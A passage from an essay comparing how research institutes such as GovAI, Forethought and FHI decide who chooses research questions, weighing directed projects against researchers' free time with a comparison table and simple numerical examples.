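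Newcomers at GovAI can take either route. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, lets fellows do independent research on a topic they choose. They spend two weeks exploring the field before they settle on a proposal with their supervisors, and GovAI's research managers help them decide which project would be most valuable. The *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, offers projects that GovAI or a partner has pitched. In summer 2026, partners included the UK's AI Security Institute. Fellows on the applied track start with someone who wants the work done, whereas Ruth had to look for such a person herself.

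According to Forethought's *Careers* page, the team discusses priorities regularly and considers fit, curiosity and motivation, but aims not to get caught up in interesting questions that aren't the most important. Senior researchers set their own direction, while junior ones have less freedom at first. In its 2025 job advertisement, Forethought expected junior researchers to start by collaborating with senior colleagues and to spend 20 to 50 per cent of their time on directions of their own. Researchers would meet the director every week.

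Researchers who are free to choose their own projects can still be swayed by what their colleagues favour. Lizka, a staff member at Forethought, wrote in *a personal take on why you should work at forethought maybe* that she had chosen nearly all her projects without instructions from above, though she spent more of her early months on other people's suggestions. She still felt drawn towards projects she thought her colleagues would approve of, even when she wasn't sure she agreed. Her manager sometimes helped her resist this.

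In the comments, Moorhouse described a list of questions that staff broadly agree someone at Forethought should work on. Others disagreed about how hard to push for impact. One worried that too much emphasis on impact can kill curiosity, but reported that some colleagues wanted more emphasis because it's easy to fill all one's time with things that are "interesting and pointless".

| | Who proposes questions | Who can refuse them | How they check importance | Free time |
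|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | Mostly researchers; grants also steered early work | Researchers, more easily once funding grew | Regular discussion, then contract renewal | Most of it in later years |
| Rethink Priorities, 2020 | Researchers, with donors steering the choice of cause | Unclear | Early feedback on ideas and drafts | Unclear |
| GovAI, Research Fellows | Fellows, guided by core priorities | Fellows have substantial autonomy | Proposal, two-year agenda and senior guidance | No stated share |
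| Forethought | Senior researchers; junior ones with colleagues | Seniors set their own direction; juniors have less freedom | Regular discussion and weekly meetings | 20 to 50 per cent for junior researchers |

Most of this evidence comes from the organisations themselves. Job advertisements are meant to attract people who like freedom. Sandberg, who worked at FHI almost from the start, warns that his account is not unbiased. Ough spoke to former staff and quotes critics, but his magazine received money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest funder. Lizka's post is more believable because it criticises her employer, but she wrote it to encourage applications.

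Even honest accounts couldn't show which arrangement works best. FHI started when hardly anyone studied existential risk, while GovAI now hires experienced researchers in a field where governments are passing laws. FHI might have produced *Superintelligence* because it gave Bostrom freedom, or because of his own ability. An organisation could provide better evidence by recording every question its staff considered, who proposed it, who turned it down and whether anybody used the answer. It could then compare assigned projects with self-chosen ones by the same people.

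### Directed work and free time

The best reason to assign questions is that somebody has to look at the whole list. If Ana and Ben each choose alone, both pick question 1 and nobody answers question 2. A director can notice this and move one of them to question 2, and can also make sure someone takes a dull question that has a deadline.

But a director's mistakes affect everyone. Suppose a director picks a good question 60 per cent of the time, and each of five researchers would do so 50 per cent of the time. If all five work on the director's choice, on average three of them are on a good question, compared with 2.5 if they choose independently. But the chance that none of them is on a good question is 40 per cent, compared with 3 per cent. The director could reduce this risk by spreading people over several questions. Directed teams can also slow to the speed of whoever gives the orders,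 as Polanyi warned.

The 3 per cent figure depends on the researchers making different mistakes. If five people share a wrong assumption, letting them choose freely won't protect the team from it. One member of Forethought's staff described its researchers as having "fairly correlated views", and another feared that it was a bit of an echo chamber. Forethought wants to hire people who think differently, though one commenter thought that working with people who rejected most of its basic assumptions would be frustrating and unproductive. Inviting such people for a week might bring some of the benefit.

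Free time lets people test ideas that a manager wouldn't approve yet, and lets junior researchers practise choosing questions. The PhD student who collected tweets about GPT-2 was supposed to be doing something else that day. If an institute sets aside time for such projects, researchers can pursue them without neglecting their other work.

The institute may also have room for researchers to pursue their own questions. If Ana and Ben each get one day a week for theirs, and their output on the assigned ones falls by a fifth, the swap yields 13.6 units instead of 17. That is still more than the 12 they would have produced full-time without swapping, even before counting anything they find on their free days. Those days reduce assigned output by 3.4 units a year, so a year of them would be worthwhile if it brought a 10 per cent chance of something worth more than 34 units.

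Researchers can waste free research time as easily as directed time. They may drift towards whatever they enjoy, or all explore the same fashionable idea, and a manager who has promised not to interfere may be slow to object. Asking researchers to show colleagues their findings every month or two would catch some of these problems without requiring anyone to justify an idea before trying it.

Free time is also easy to take away. When a funder wants a report by Friday, Ana's free day is the obvious time to write it, and after a few such weeks she no longer has one. If the institute wants to keep the day, it shouldn't count those hours as available when it promises work to funders. If Ana has to work on her free day in an emergency, the institute should give her an extra one the following week.
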